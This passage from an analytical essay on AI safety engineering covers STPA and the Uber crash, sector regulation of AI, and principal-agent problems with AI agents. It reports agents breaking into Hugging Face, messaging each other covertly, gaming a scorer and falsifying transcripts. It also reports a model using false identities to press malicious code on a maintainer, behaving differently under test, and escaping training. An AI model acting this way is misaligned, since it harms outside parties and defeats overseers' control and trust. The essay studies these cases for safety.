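| The command lasts too long or stops too soon. | The software suppressed braking for a full second after it had registered the emergency. |

The analyst can ask the same about commands from managers and governments. Uber had two people in each car until autumn 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person so it could run more cars.

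The last step is to find scenarios that would explain each unsafe command. Uber told the NTSB that it suppressed braking because false alarms might make the car swerve or brake violently. It switched off Volvo's system because that system's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes had no way to resolve conflicting commands. Supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's before the crash.

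Building scenarios takes more imagination than the earlier steps of STPA. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) acknowledges that new practitioners may get stuck at this step and offers them a formal structure that also helps reviewers find gaps.

### Which causes depended on machine learning?

The NTSB's account of the crash gives enough detail to roughly sort the causes by whether they depended on machine learning, although the NTSB did not do this itself.

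The changing classifications most probably came from machine learning. Software that recognises objects from laser, radar and camera data generally learns to do so from examples, and nobody would have written a rule that classified a woman with a bicycle as a car.

Most of the other causes of the Uber crash were conventional engineering or management decisions. Engineers chose to discard an object's history whenever its classification changed. They also didn't design the software to expect pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its human operators for this and the operators said they routinely met such pedestrians. The limits on braking, the disabled Volvo system, the missing second operator and the unwatched recordings also resulted from conventional decisions, as did Arizona's policy of letting companies test without first showing how they would manage the risk.

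The one-second delay is harder to classify. It was a conventional rule, but Uber introduced it because the learned perception software was too unreliable to trust, and the delay weakened the car's response to real emergencies.

The learned cause still mattered, even though there were more conventional ones. If the software had consistently classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, it could have predicted her path from her movement, and the crash might not have happened. But several other changes might also have prevented it. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its own braking system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so its results are optimistic, but a British test centre got broadly similar results with a real car and a dummy.

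Volvo's system may well have contained learned software too, since it had to recognise pedestrians through a camera. It was valuable as a second check built by a different company. This kind of redundancy is an established safety method, and it would probably have prevented the Tempe crash.

A month before the crash, an analyst using STPA could have written "the software does not register that a pedestrian is in the car's path" and asked what would happen next, without foreseeing the strange sequence of classifications. She would have found that the car would rely entirely on one person who had little to do, which is a known weakness of automated systems. STPA can therefore deal with a learned component's errors without anyone predicting each one.

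STPA could not have shown how often the error would occur on a route that Uber's cars had travelled about 50,000 times before the crash. It is a qualitative method, so it can show that a car needs another safeguard but not whether one is enough.

Carl Macrae, who studies safety in organisations, also used the Uber crash to examine how autonomous systems fail. His SOTEC framework sorts the sources of risk into structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (related to what people know) and cultural. In *The AI Two-Step*, Ansell cites Macrae's finding that the failure also involved weak supervision, gaps in safety expertise, poor interfaces between people and machines, and the lack of formal safety management or regulatory requirements.

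Macrae's list largely agrees with the NTSB's, but this is weaker support than it seems because both rest on the same accident. An investigator whose framework has a heading for culture will also tend to find something to put under it. Investigators can use Macrae's headings to remember where to look, and a control structure to work out who could have stopped the accident and what they would have needed to know.

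### From cars to general-purpose models

In 2024, Shalaleh Rismani, Roel Dobbe and AJung Moon applied STPA to a simple statistical model, a system that learned by trial and error, and a generative model. They concluded that its main steps carried over with a few adaptations.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, extended STPA to "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones. He observed that the leading AI companies' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic way of identifying hazards. In one scenario, where a company uses an AI agent of unknown trustworthiness for its own research, he found possible causes of hazards in staff, management and deadlines as well as in software.

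The exercise shows that an analyst can draw a control structure around a frontier model and use it to get specific answers. It is weaker evidence that the method finds the most important hazards. Mylius compared his results with a safety case outline that was not meant to be complete, so finding more causes was not very hard. He analysed a hypothetical deployment and recommends a trial on a real system with information from its developers. He also accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

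Mylius did not measure what STPA missed, which would require a different kind of study. Leveson and Thomas mention comparisons in which analysts studied a conventional system without being told that it had already had an accident, and only those using STPA found the cause. Researchers could run the same test on a system that contains AI by giving analysts a description of it and withholding the record of its failures.

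STPA may well fall short at its fourth step. When a conventional rule causes an unsafe command, finding the reason usually suggests the repair. Uber, for example, eventually removed the one-second delay. When a learned component causes the command, the analyst may learn only that the model misclassified the pedestrian. More training might help, but it can also cause unintended changes in other behaviour. Kroll and colleagues left open whether STPA needs changes for components that learn from examples, and the fourth step is a good place to look for the answer.

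An analyst can avoid the problem by assuming that the learned component might give any of its commands at any time, and making the rest of the system safe under that assumption. This is feasible for a car because the software can only steer, brake and accelerate. A program that can write and run other programs has no such short list of commands, so the control structure would be incomplete.

### Safe on paper

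Critics of formal safety methods also worry that an organisation can complete all the steps and remain just as dangerous. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the loss, found that those who prepared it had treated it largely as paperwork, because people assumed that an aircraft that had flown for decades must be safe.

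Uber had a similar gap between its documents and its practice. Its policy required drug tests before employment and after a crash, but the operator in Tempe never took one. The phone ban was part of a booklet that employees did not have to sign. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the ban, dismissed nine and retrained the others, but it still checked recordings only occasionally. A diagram of Uber's control structure could have included an arrow from the camera to the supervisor without showing how rarely anyone watched the recordings.

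Mylius replies that analysts can keep STPA focused on action by starting with the losses that matter most and using the results directly in safety decisions. He cites a pilot study at Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of an online service. They found several defects, and catching these early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

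This is a good answer to the charge that the method is necessarily paperwork. But the Google estimate is a judgement made after the incidents, and Google's engineers wanted to find the faults and had the authority to correct them. An analyst at Uber would have had to ask managers to put back an employee they had just removed to save labour. The analyst could have used STPA to make that request more precise, for instance by asking when a supervisor last watched a recording, but the managers could still have refused.

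After the crash, Uber created a safety department separate from its developers and hired people with experience in aviation safety. It brought back the second operator, kept Volvo's braking system on and installed a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away. It expected a full safety management system to take four to five years to put in place. Uber adopted these established remedies only after someone had died and Arizona had suspended its tests. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for managing the risks before giving them permits, so that a company would have to convince someone outside it that the plan was adequate.

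### What regulators kept and what they replaced

Regulators have to say which of their existing rules no longer fit AI, so the assumptions they abandon are useful but imperfect evidence of whether AI creates new difficulties. A new document about AI doesn't by itself prove that it does, since an agency may write one because a law requires it or because companies want to know where they stand.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC addressed this question across industries in a 2024 technical report, TR 5469. According to Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, the report classifies AI technology by how far existing safety standards apply to it. Engineers can use those standards to develop and review Class I technology fully and Class II technology partly, but existing techniques do not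 work for Class III. The report thus allows for components that are new in kind, at least relative to existing standards. It is guidance, and the standard meant to follow it, TS 22440, was still under development when Flehmig and colleagues wrote.

The report also classifies AI by how it is used, which can matter more than the technology. Flehmig and colleagues designed a system for refuelling ships with hydrogen, which burns easily and is hard to detect. Their AI forecasts how leaked gas will spread through an enclosed space so that operators can act early. A separate, conventional device automatically shuts everything down when the gas is concentrated enough to burn. If the forecast is wrong, the operators may stop unnecessarily or act too late to avoid a costly shutdown, but the automatic shutdown still works.

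The established methods are sufficient here because the AI is not part of the safety function. Flehmig and colleagues tested their forecasts on published measurements from a rectangular channel, not on a ship, so they have demonstrated the design more than its performance. The arrangement also requires a conventional device that can do the critical job, such as a gas sensor that triggers a shutdown. It would not work where the critical job is recognising a child on a road, because no simple sensor can do that.

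In aviation, the usual checks on critical software work poorly when a learned component does the critical job itself. For the most critical conventional software, developers have to trace every requirement to the code and run tests that execute all of it. With a neural network, they cannot trace a requirement such as recognising a runway in the usual way, because no line of code corresponds to that task. Checking that the tests execute all the code is also almost meaningless, because a single picture can execute nearly all of it.

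The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore introduced "learning assurance". Developers have to show that their training data represent the conditions in which the aircraft will fly, keep separate data for testing, and provide evidence that the model will perform well on inputs that were not in the training data. EASA issued the second edition of its guidance in March 2024 and opened a consultation on more detailed specifications in November 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the industry, have been drafting a similar joint standard.

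Carmakers already had two standards to build on. ISO 26262 covers electronics that malfunction, and ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. The Tempe car reported no fault during the trip, so it would have needed the second standard. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds requirements for AI, including how developers select and maintain their data. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue before there is agreement on a full standard.

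The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new review before a manufacturer makes a significant change to a medical device, which is awkward if the manufacturer wants to retrain a model every few months. In a "predetermined change control plan", the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another review. A company might get approval to retrain an X-ray model for new scanners, but it would need a new review to make the model diagnose a different disease.

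The nuclear regulators of the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada published joint principles on AI in September 2024. They kept their existing safety requirements and advised designers to plan for the AI's failure, partly because there is no well-established way to calculate how likely that failure is.

| Sector | Document and stage | What regulators or standards bodies kept | What they added | Old assumption |
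|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, EASA | Guidance (March 2024); consultation on specifications (from November 2025) | Stricter evidence for more dangerous functions | Learning assurance | Engineers can trace each requirement to code. |
| Aviation, SAE and EUROCAE | ARP6983/ED-324, still a draft in 2025 | Established processes for aircraft systems | A development process for learned components | Engineers can trace each requirement to code. |
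| Cars | ISO/PAS 8800 (December 2024) | ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | Requirements for data and for a safety argument about the AI | Written requirements fully describe what a part must do. |
| Medical devices, FDA | Final guidance (December 2024) | Review before sale, and again for changes outside the plan | Approval of specified changes in advance | The version in use is the version that the FDA reviewed. |
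| Nuclear power | Joint principles (September 2024) | Existing requirements and independent layers of protection | Advice on AI failures that engineers cannot quantify | Each part has a credible failure rate. |

Some of these assumptions had already broken down before AI, which has mainly made the existing problems more frequent. Conventional software had already made failure rates doubtful, which is partly why Leveson developed STPA. Manufacturers were also updating medical software long before they retrained models, and the US Congress authorised change control plans in 2022 for medical devices in general.

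Traceability is the best candidate for a new difficulty that AI introduces. Developers of conventional software often traced their requirements badly, but they could do it better with more effort. Effort doesn't help when a learned component has to recognise a runway, because no line of code does the recognising and the requirement can't be traced to one. Learning assurance is a sensible replacement for tracing, but there is little evidence yet of how well it works. Checking the data and the test score would not have distinguished D'Amour and colleagues' models, which differed mainly under unfamiliar conditions. Engineers will need a record of how learned components perform in critical service to find out whether EASA's additional checks do better, and aviation has barely begun to build one.

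The FDA's plan also relies on the manufacturer stating the device's purpose, so that a reviewer can tell which changes go beyond it. A manufacturer can do this for a model that detects fractures in X-rays, but a hospital can give a general-purpose assistant a new task by typing a different instruction, without changing the model.

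## Does it matter that AI agents choose their own means?

An AI agent receives a goal and chooses its own sequence of actions to reach it. When a hospital gives a general-purpose assistant a new task, such as finding scanner appointments for forty patients, it usually describes the result it wants and leaves the steps to the software. Van de Poel put such components in a category of their own. The traffic light, which Norvig uses as a precedent for autonomy, is a poor comparison for them.

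Delegation between people is a better analogy for the use of AI agents. Owners hire managers and patients consult surgeons to find means that the owners and patients could not have spelled out themselves. If AI agents raise only the same difficulties as human delegation, institutions have been dealing with those difficulties for centuries.

### Delegating to someone with other aims

In economics, a principal is someone who delegates work, and an agent is the person who does it. The principal-agent problem is that the agent usually knows more about the work than the principal does, and may want something different. Suppose an estate agent earns 2 per cent of the price of a house. Another month of viewings might add £10,000 to the price, but the estate agent would earn only £200 for the extra month. If he advises the seller to accept today's offer, she can't easily tell whether the advice serves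 her interests or his.

In theory she could solve this with a complete contract, which would state what the agent earns for every action in every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why nobody writes one. A farmer's promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but neither side means that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

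They argue that AI designers are in the same position. Many AI systems learn from a reward function, a rule that scores whatever the system does in each situation. Designers want the score to match what people value, but they can make it match only in the situations they have thought about. OpenAI once trained a program on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The program scored highly by circling the same few targets and never finished the race.

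| Why contracts have gaps | Example between people | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can think of everything. | A supply contract does not mention hurricanes. | A reward for moving boxes does not mention the vase in the way. |
| Filling the gaps costs too much. | A landlord does not list every way to damage a flat. | Designers stop adding cases to the reward. |
| Nobody can verify what matters. | A client cannot prove that an adviser was careless. | Engineers do not know how to score considerate driving. |
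| The parties expect to settle details later. | A builder and an owner agree on changes as the work proceeds. | Developers revise the reward after seeing how the system behaves. |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and "largely unavoidable", so designers should plan for them as good contract lawyers do. Economists suggest that a school that pays teachers by test results may get less teaching of creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, and may do better to pay a fixed salary. By the same reasoning, the designer of a self-driving car might reward speed less than she could, because she has no reliable way to reward consideration for other drivers.

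Organisations also acquire aims that their founders did not choose. In *I Think, Therefore AI*, the computer scientist Hillis (2015) described governments and corporations as semi-autonomous constructions. People designed them to serve the common good, but their goals drifted over time from what the designers intended. These institutions still feed billions of people, and Hillis expected thinking machines to be like them, "only more so".

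That would make AI agents new only in degree. But a corporation acts through people, and the remedies against it work through people too. A court can't imprison a company, but it can imprison the finance director, which gives the next one a reason to obey the law.

### What fills the gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point to a difference between robots and people. A robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room will knock over a vase that later appears in its path, because its reward covers only boxes. A person whose contract pays only for boxes will walk around the vase. She knows that her employer might charge her for the damage or dismiss her, that other employers might hear about it, and that she would feel ashamed. Law and custom add unwritten terms to her contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suspect that AI designers will need some way to connect their systems to law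 and custom, since listing all of a society's norms is as hopeless as writing a complete contract.

An incident in Philadelphia followed the same pattern. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to the police, and the model filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The form was marked as spam and never reached the police, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Few people hired to try out web pages would need to be told in writing not to do this.

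In 2018 the robot seemed mainly to lack knowledge, since it had no information about what a vase was worth. A current language model has been trained on a lot of text about law and manners and can usually describe what a decent employee would do, but it may not act accordingly.

### What each remedy relies on

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) uses the same economic theory but reaches a less comforting conclusion. Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, agrees that AI agents raise old problems. In his example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a shopping platform within a few months. A human manager with those instructions would also know more than the owner, have to guess at unstated limits, and perhaps hire others to help. But Kolt has doubts about the remedies for these problems, because people developed them for human beings.

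Paying an agent a bonus or a share of the profits works if the agent wants something the principal can give. An AI agent has no use for money unless somebody builds in a desire for it. Kolt notes that this would be a mistake, because an agent that cared about its own wealth would acquire the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control.

Training influences an AI agent partly as pay influences an employee, since developers score a model's behavior and reinforce what scores well. In one respect it is more powerful than a salary, because it changes what the agent tends to do and not only what it stands to gain. But a hospital that rents an agent usually has little or no control over its training, and the developer's scoring has the gaps that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe.

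Kolt adds that incentives may address the wrong problem. Human agents often do harm because they are disloyal, whereas AI agents often do it because they are incompetent, as when a customer-service agent misstates a company's policy. This describes the agents of early 2025 well, but not the incidents of 2026, in which agents did unwanted things with great skill.

Fines, prison sentences and bad reputations deter people who have something to lose. AI agents do not by default value money, freedom or the good opinion of others. Penalties can still fall on the company that builds or uses the agent, which helps if the company could have prevented the harm. Kolt makes liability one of his three principles for governing agents, along with making their activity visible and taking account of people other than the user. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) objects that proposals like Kolt's rely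 on the common law and leave out other legal systems. This limits his legal argument more than his economic one, because a hospital in France has as much trouble knowing what its agent is doing as a hospital in the United States.

**Monitoring.** Supervising an agent requires an accurate record that someone can read and understand in time. Supervision of human agents was never complete either, because principals often hire an agent for knowledge they lack. An AI agent can also act faster than a person can follow, so developers use other AI systems to monitor it. Kolt calls this promising but warns that the monitoring systems can fail in the same ways as the agents they monitor.

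**Dismissal** requires the principal to notice the problem, be able to stop the agent, and be able to tolerate the interruption. A developer can have an advantage over an employer here, because it can withdraw every copy of a model that the developer itself runs. Kolt worries that an agent may be doing work too important to interrupt, or may be able to resist being stopped.

Under the common law, an agent may normally appoint a subagent only with the principal's consent, or in an emergency when the principal can't be reached. The rule relies on each person in the chain knowing whose permission they need.

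### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. There are two detailed accounts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's findings. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risk, learned during six days at OpenAI. The researchers took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

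The test asked each agent to break into a piece of practice software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and before the incident OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks found that they could leave messages for one another in an internal store of software. Roughly 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 took part in the attack.

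Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the hidden codes without doing the tasks, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on attempts to look up solutions. Either way, the attack was pointless, because OpenAI's scorer did not make the check the agents were trying to get around.

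### An organisation that missed the signs

Much of this history resembles the Challenger and Uber accidents. An OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to a run of the same test. According to OpenAI's technical report, on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents then overloaded the software store and caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI took the store offline, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, but the leaders responsible for the response still did not understand what the message board meant. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. OpenAI's alarms led it to investigate on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported a break-in.

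OpenAI also had safeguards that it did not use on these tests. Elsewhere, it already ran software that reads models' written reasoning and flags dangerous plans. The company estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In a later evaluation, it found that adding the software and standing instructions it uses in ChatGPT could make such break-ins more than 100 times rarer. Uber had likewise switched off Volvo's braking system and did not watch its recordings. OpenAI had a better reason than Uber because it wanted to measure what the models could do without restraints, but removing the restraints was also a reason to watch the models more closely.

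The scoring was also at fault, because an agent that admitted defeat got the same failing mark as one caught cheating. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, examined the scoring with two co-authors, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which relays an article in *Fortune*.

A little algebra shows why this matters. Give a pass a score of 1 and a fail a score of 0, and let p be the probability that a cheat succeeds. Cheating then earns p on average and honesty earns nothing, so training favours any cheat with the slightest chance. Now suppose the scorer awards a points for admitting that a task is impossible and deducts c points for a cheat it detects. Cheating pays only if

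p − (1 − p)c > a, so p > (a + c)/(1 + c)

With a = 0.2 and c = 3, a cheat has to work more than 80 per cent of the time to be worthwhile. OpenAI is now training models with scorers that reward them for recognising a broken task and stopping. This old remedy should help, but it won't deter cheats that the scorer almost never detects, and it may even favour them over ones that are easier to detect.

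### Behaviour that nobody asked for

Other facts fit the organisational explanation less well. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack another company, and nobody designed a way for agents with separate tasks to work together. OpenAI believes their tendency to do so grew out of training that taught agents to work in teams. It also found that forbidden communication became more common during one training run. The agents got out by exploiting flaws in the software store that its makers did not know about, so OpenAI could not have closed them by following a checklist.

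Many of the agents also recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One noted that its instructions did not cover Hugging Face, and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as though it now had authorisation. People also make this mistake under pressure, as when a clerk takes a colleague's word that the owner has consented. Some agents refused to take part because the attack was unethical. Unlike the robot with the vase, the agents that joined in apparently knew the norm but lacked whatever makes most employees act on it.

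The record was not fully reliable either. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. The volume of evidence forced the investigators to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

OpenAI first treated the Hugging Face break-in as mainly a security matter, but later concluded that models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks had driven it, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect similar incidents as agents become more capable, even with better security controls. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from several major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, as The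 Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports, so one badly run company is not the whole explanation. However, these companies use similar training methods and compete on similar deadlines, so they could all share an organisational cause.

The organisational facts explain why nobody stopped the agents. Two of them, the impossible tasks and the faulty scoring, also explain part of why the agents needed stopping, but not all of it. A manager who sets impossible targets and ignores warnings can expect some fraud from human staff too, but she would not expect 700 of them to take part in a burglary.

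### Does this break an assumption?

Many safety calculations assume that a failing part, such as a corroded valve, does not look for gaps in its safeguards. The agents in July kept trying different routes until they found one that OpenAI had left open, so it is unwise to multiply the failure rates of separate barriers as if they were independent.

Thieves and dishonest employees also search for gaps, so this assumption failed before AI. Security engineers therefore already have methods for insiders they can't trust, such as giving each person as little access as possible and requiring two people to approve a payment. OpenAI is taking the same approach in its repairs by isolating its tests more strictly, adding barriers so that one breach does not open the whole network, and requiring monitors on tests of its most capable models.

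But these methods were meant to work alongside people's honesty and fear of punishment. A bank doesn't guard every drawer, because most clerks who find one unlocked are honest or afraid of prison. A conspiracy of 700 clerks would also probably leak within a day, because someone would want to save their own job. Nobody has shown that AI developers can count on agents to hold back or expose each other for similar reasons, so isolation and monitoring have to prevent misconduct that conscience and fear would prevent in a bank. In that respect, AI adds a new kind of difficulty. Training may eventually provide a substitute for conscience, and the refusals by some agents suggest that it sometimes does already.

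Access controls are also an imperfect fit for agents. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance on "control incidents", in which a highly capable agent breaches the limits of its task without instructions from its operator or an attacker. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article on the guidance, notes that permission to use a tool is not permission for every use of it. For example, a research agent may need to read a software project's code but should not write to the people who maintain it. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle of least privilege works best where an engineer can separate acceptable uses from unacceptable ones in advance.

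There is not yet much evidence that the new barriers are enough. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging inadequate testing and safeguards. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint describes an agent that escaped during training on 20 September, after the company had strengthened its security. OpenAI allegedly detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours. In August the company had said that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity if they could not rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. The complaint also claims that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control but had made only 27 public. No court has tested these allegations, and a loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack.

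The lawsuit applies Kolt's remaining remedy, penalising the company. California seeks up to $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe up to $200,000, which would hardly deter a company of OpenAI's size. An order to change how the company runs its tests would probably matter more.

### Behaving differently under test

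Testing an agent in advance is useful only if it behaves similarly afterwards. An agent with test awareness, the recognition that it is being tested, may behave differently once the test is over. OpenAI's agents had read a paper describing their test and some of the test's published code, and they used both to reason about how to satisfy the scorer.

The belief that something is only a test can also make an agent more dangerous. In the summer of 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, gave agents a hacking exercise with access to the live internet. Eurasia Review reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions outside the exercise, across 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to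 accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The evaluators had deliberately disabled some safeguards, so 10 in 122 is not a failure rate for products on sale.

AISI and Anthropic published follow-up studies on 23 October. AISI restarted Mythos 5 from a summary of its work so far, edited to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked no less often, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. It often agreed that attacking would be harmful and then attacked, or wrongly concluded that the target was simulated. It never mistook a simulated target for a real one. Ordinary confusion would produce errors in both directions, so AISI calls this "motivated reasoning", in which the model favoured whatever conclusion allowed it to continue.

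The experiment's result has another possible explanation. Evaluators can write anything they like in a test, so a model that has been through many tests may have learned to discount what it is told about its situation. That would still be a serious problem for anyone who relied on telling an agent the truth.

Anthropic replayed the episode from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of the replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The gap suggests that the behaviour depends on how developers build and train a model, so they can probably reduce it. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to act this way.

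Defenders of Norvig's view can cite a good precedent for products that behave differently when tested. Until 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test, partly from how little the steering wheel moves when a car runs on rollers. The software kept emissions low during the test, but on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by using portable instruments to measure the cars' emissions on ordinary roads.

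But people wrote Volkswagen's software to do this, so investigators could look for the instruction in the code and ask who had ordered it. Engineers could remove the instruction, and American courts sent two of the company's employees to prison. Nobody at Anthropic wrote an instruction to deceive the maintainer of a software project, so there is no such instruction to remove and nobody to prosecute for writing it. Developers do choose what training rewards, though, and OpenAI found that one of its training runs had reinforced cheating of the kind that led to the break-in. But a company can reward a result carelessly without anyone there knowing what the model has learned, which is a different failing from ordering a fraud.

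Road testing, which caught Volkswagen, is harder to apply to AI agents. Volkswagen's software recognized a test by a short list of signs, so testers could defeat it by driving the car outdoors. An agent can use anything it reads as a clue that it is being tested, so evaluators have to make the whole test resemble real work or watch the agent while it does real work. AISI's exercise came close to a road test because it used the live internet, and a real person had to reject the malicious code.

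## What happens when many institutions rely on the same model?

The malicious code in AISI's exercise did no known harm because the project's maintainer, who had not written it, reviewed and rejected it. Institutions rely on second checks like this wherever mistakes could do serious harm. A radiologist asks a colleague to read a difficult scan, a claimant appeals to a tribunal, and a hospital keeps a backup generator. A second check is useful only if it catches some of what the first one missed, so all these arrangements assume that errors are at least partly independent.

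Suppose a benefits agency uses a language model to assess claims, and the tribunal's clerks use the same model to summarise appeals. If the model misreads a claimant's payslip during the assessment, it may well misread it again during the appeal, so the appeal may not give her an independent second review.

### What a second check is worth

Suppose two checkers each miss 5 per cent of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 5 per cent of 5 per cent, or 0.25 per cent. If their misses are correlated, the figure is

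P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here p is the probability that one checker misses an error, and p² is the probability that both miss it if they are independent. The correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0 for independent checkers and 1 for checkers that always miss the same errors. Correlation can add at most p(1 − p) to the probability that both miss an error. When ρ is 1, the expression equals p, because the second checker catches no errors that the first one misses.

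| Correlation ρ | Share of errors that both miss | Out of 10,000 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 25 |
| 0.1 | 0.73% | 73 |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 263 |
| 1 | 5% | 500 |

With a correlation of 0.5, about ten times as many errors get through as with independent checkers. The second checker still catches 95 per cent of all errors, but fewer than half of those the first one missed. Nobody can tell this from the two checkers' separate scores. An agency would have to give both the same set of known errors and count how many both missed.

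### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Software engineers tested the independence assumption long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority's answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide whether radar reflections came from a threatening object. The students were not allowed to discuss the work. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out shared faults.

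The programs then ran on a million further inputs. Six never failed, and the rest were right more than 99 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and eight failed together on some inputs. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working separately would make the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder than others. When asked which parts had been hardest, the students gave similar answers.

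In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from five vendors. The agents wrote 23 programs in each of three programming languages. The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) compares the results.

| Who wrote the programs | Joint failures expected if independent | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, in Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
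| AI agents, in Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, in Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, in Rust | 6 | 424 |

Using five vendors did not make the agents' failures independent. Their Pascal programs failed together about 70 times as often as would be expected if failures were independent, compared with ten times for the students' programs. The agents' ratio is large because each of their programs rarely failed, which makes the expected number of joint failures tiny, so it does not show that the agents were worse programmers. Everyone also worked from the same specification, which may have caused some of the shared mistakes.

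Some proponents of N-version programming disputed the 1986 experiment, but it concluded only that engineers should use the method with care and allow for shared errors when they calculate reliability. Engineers can make that allowance when failures are fairly common. Butler and Finelli found in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently when software must almost never fail, because testers would see too few failures to count.

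### Do different language models make different mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it measured how often they chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Each question had three wrong answers, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The actual pairs agreed 60 per cent of the time on average. In a second set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had nine wrong answers, pairs agreed 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent for random choice.

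Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to almost every question that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models.

The 60 per cent figure measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so it differs from the ρ in the formula, which depends on how often both are wrong together. Both measures matter to an institution. Staff can at least see that something is wrong when two models give different wrong answers, but the same wrong answer from both looks like confirmation.

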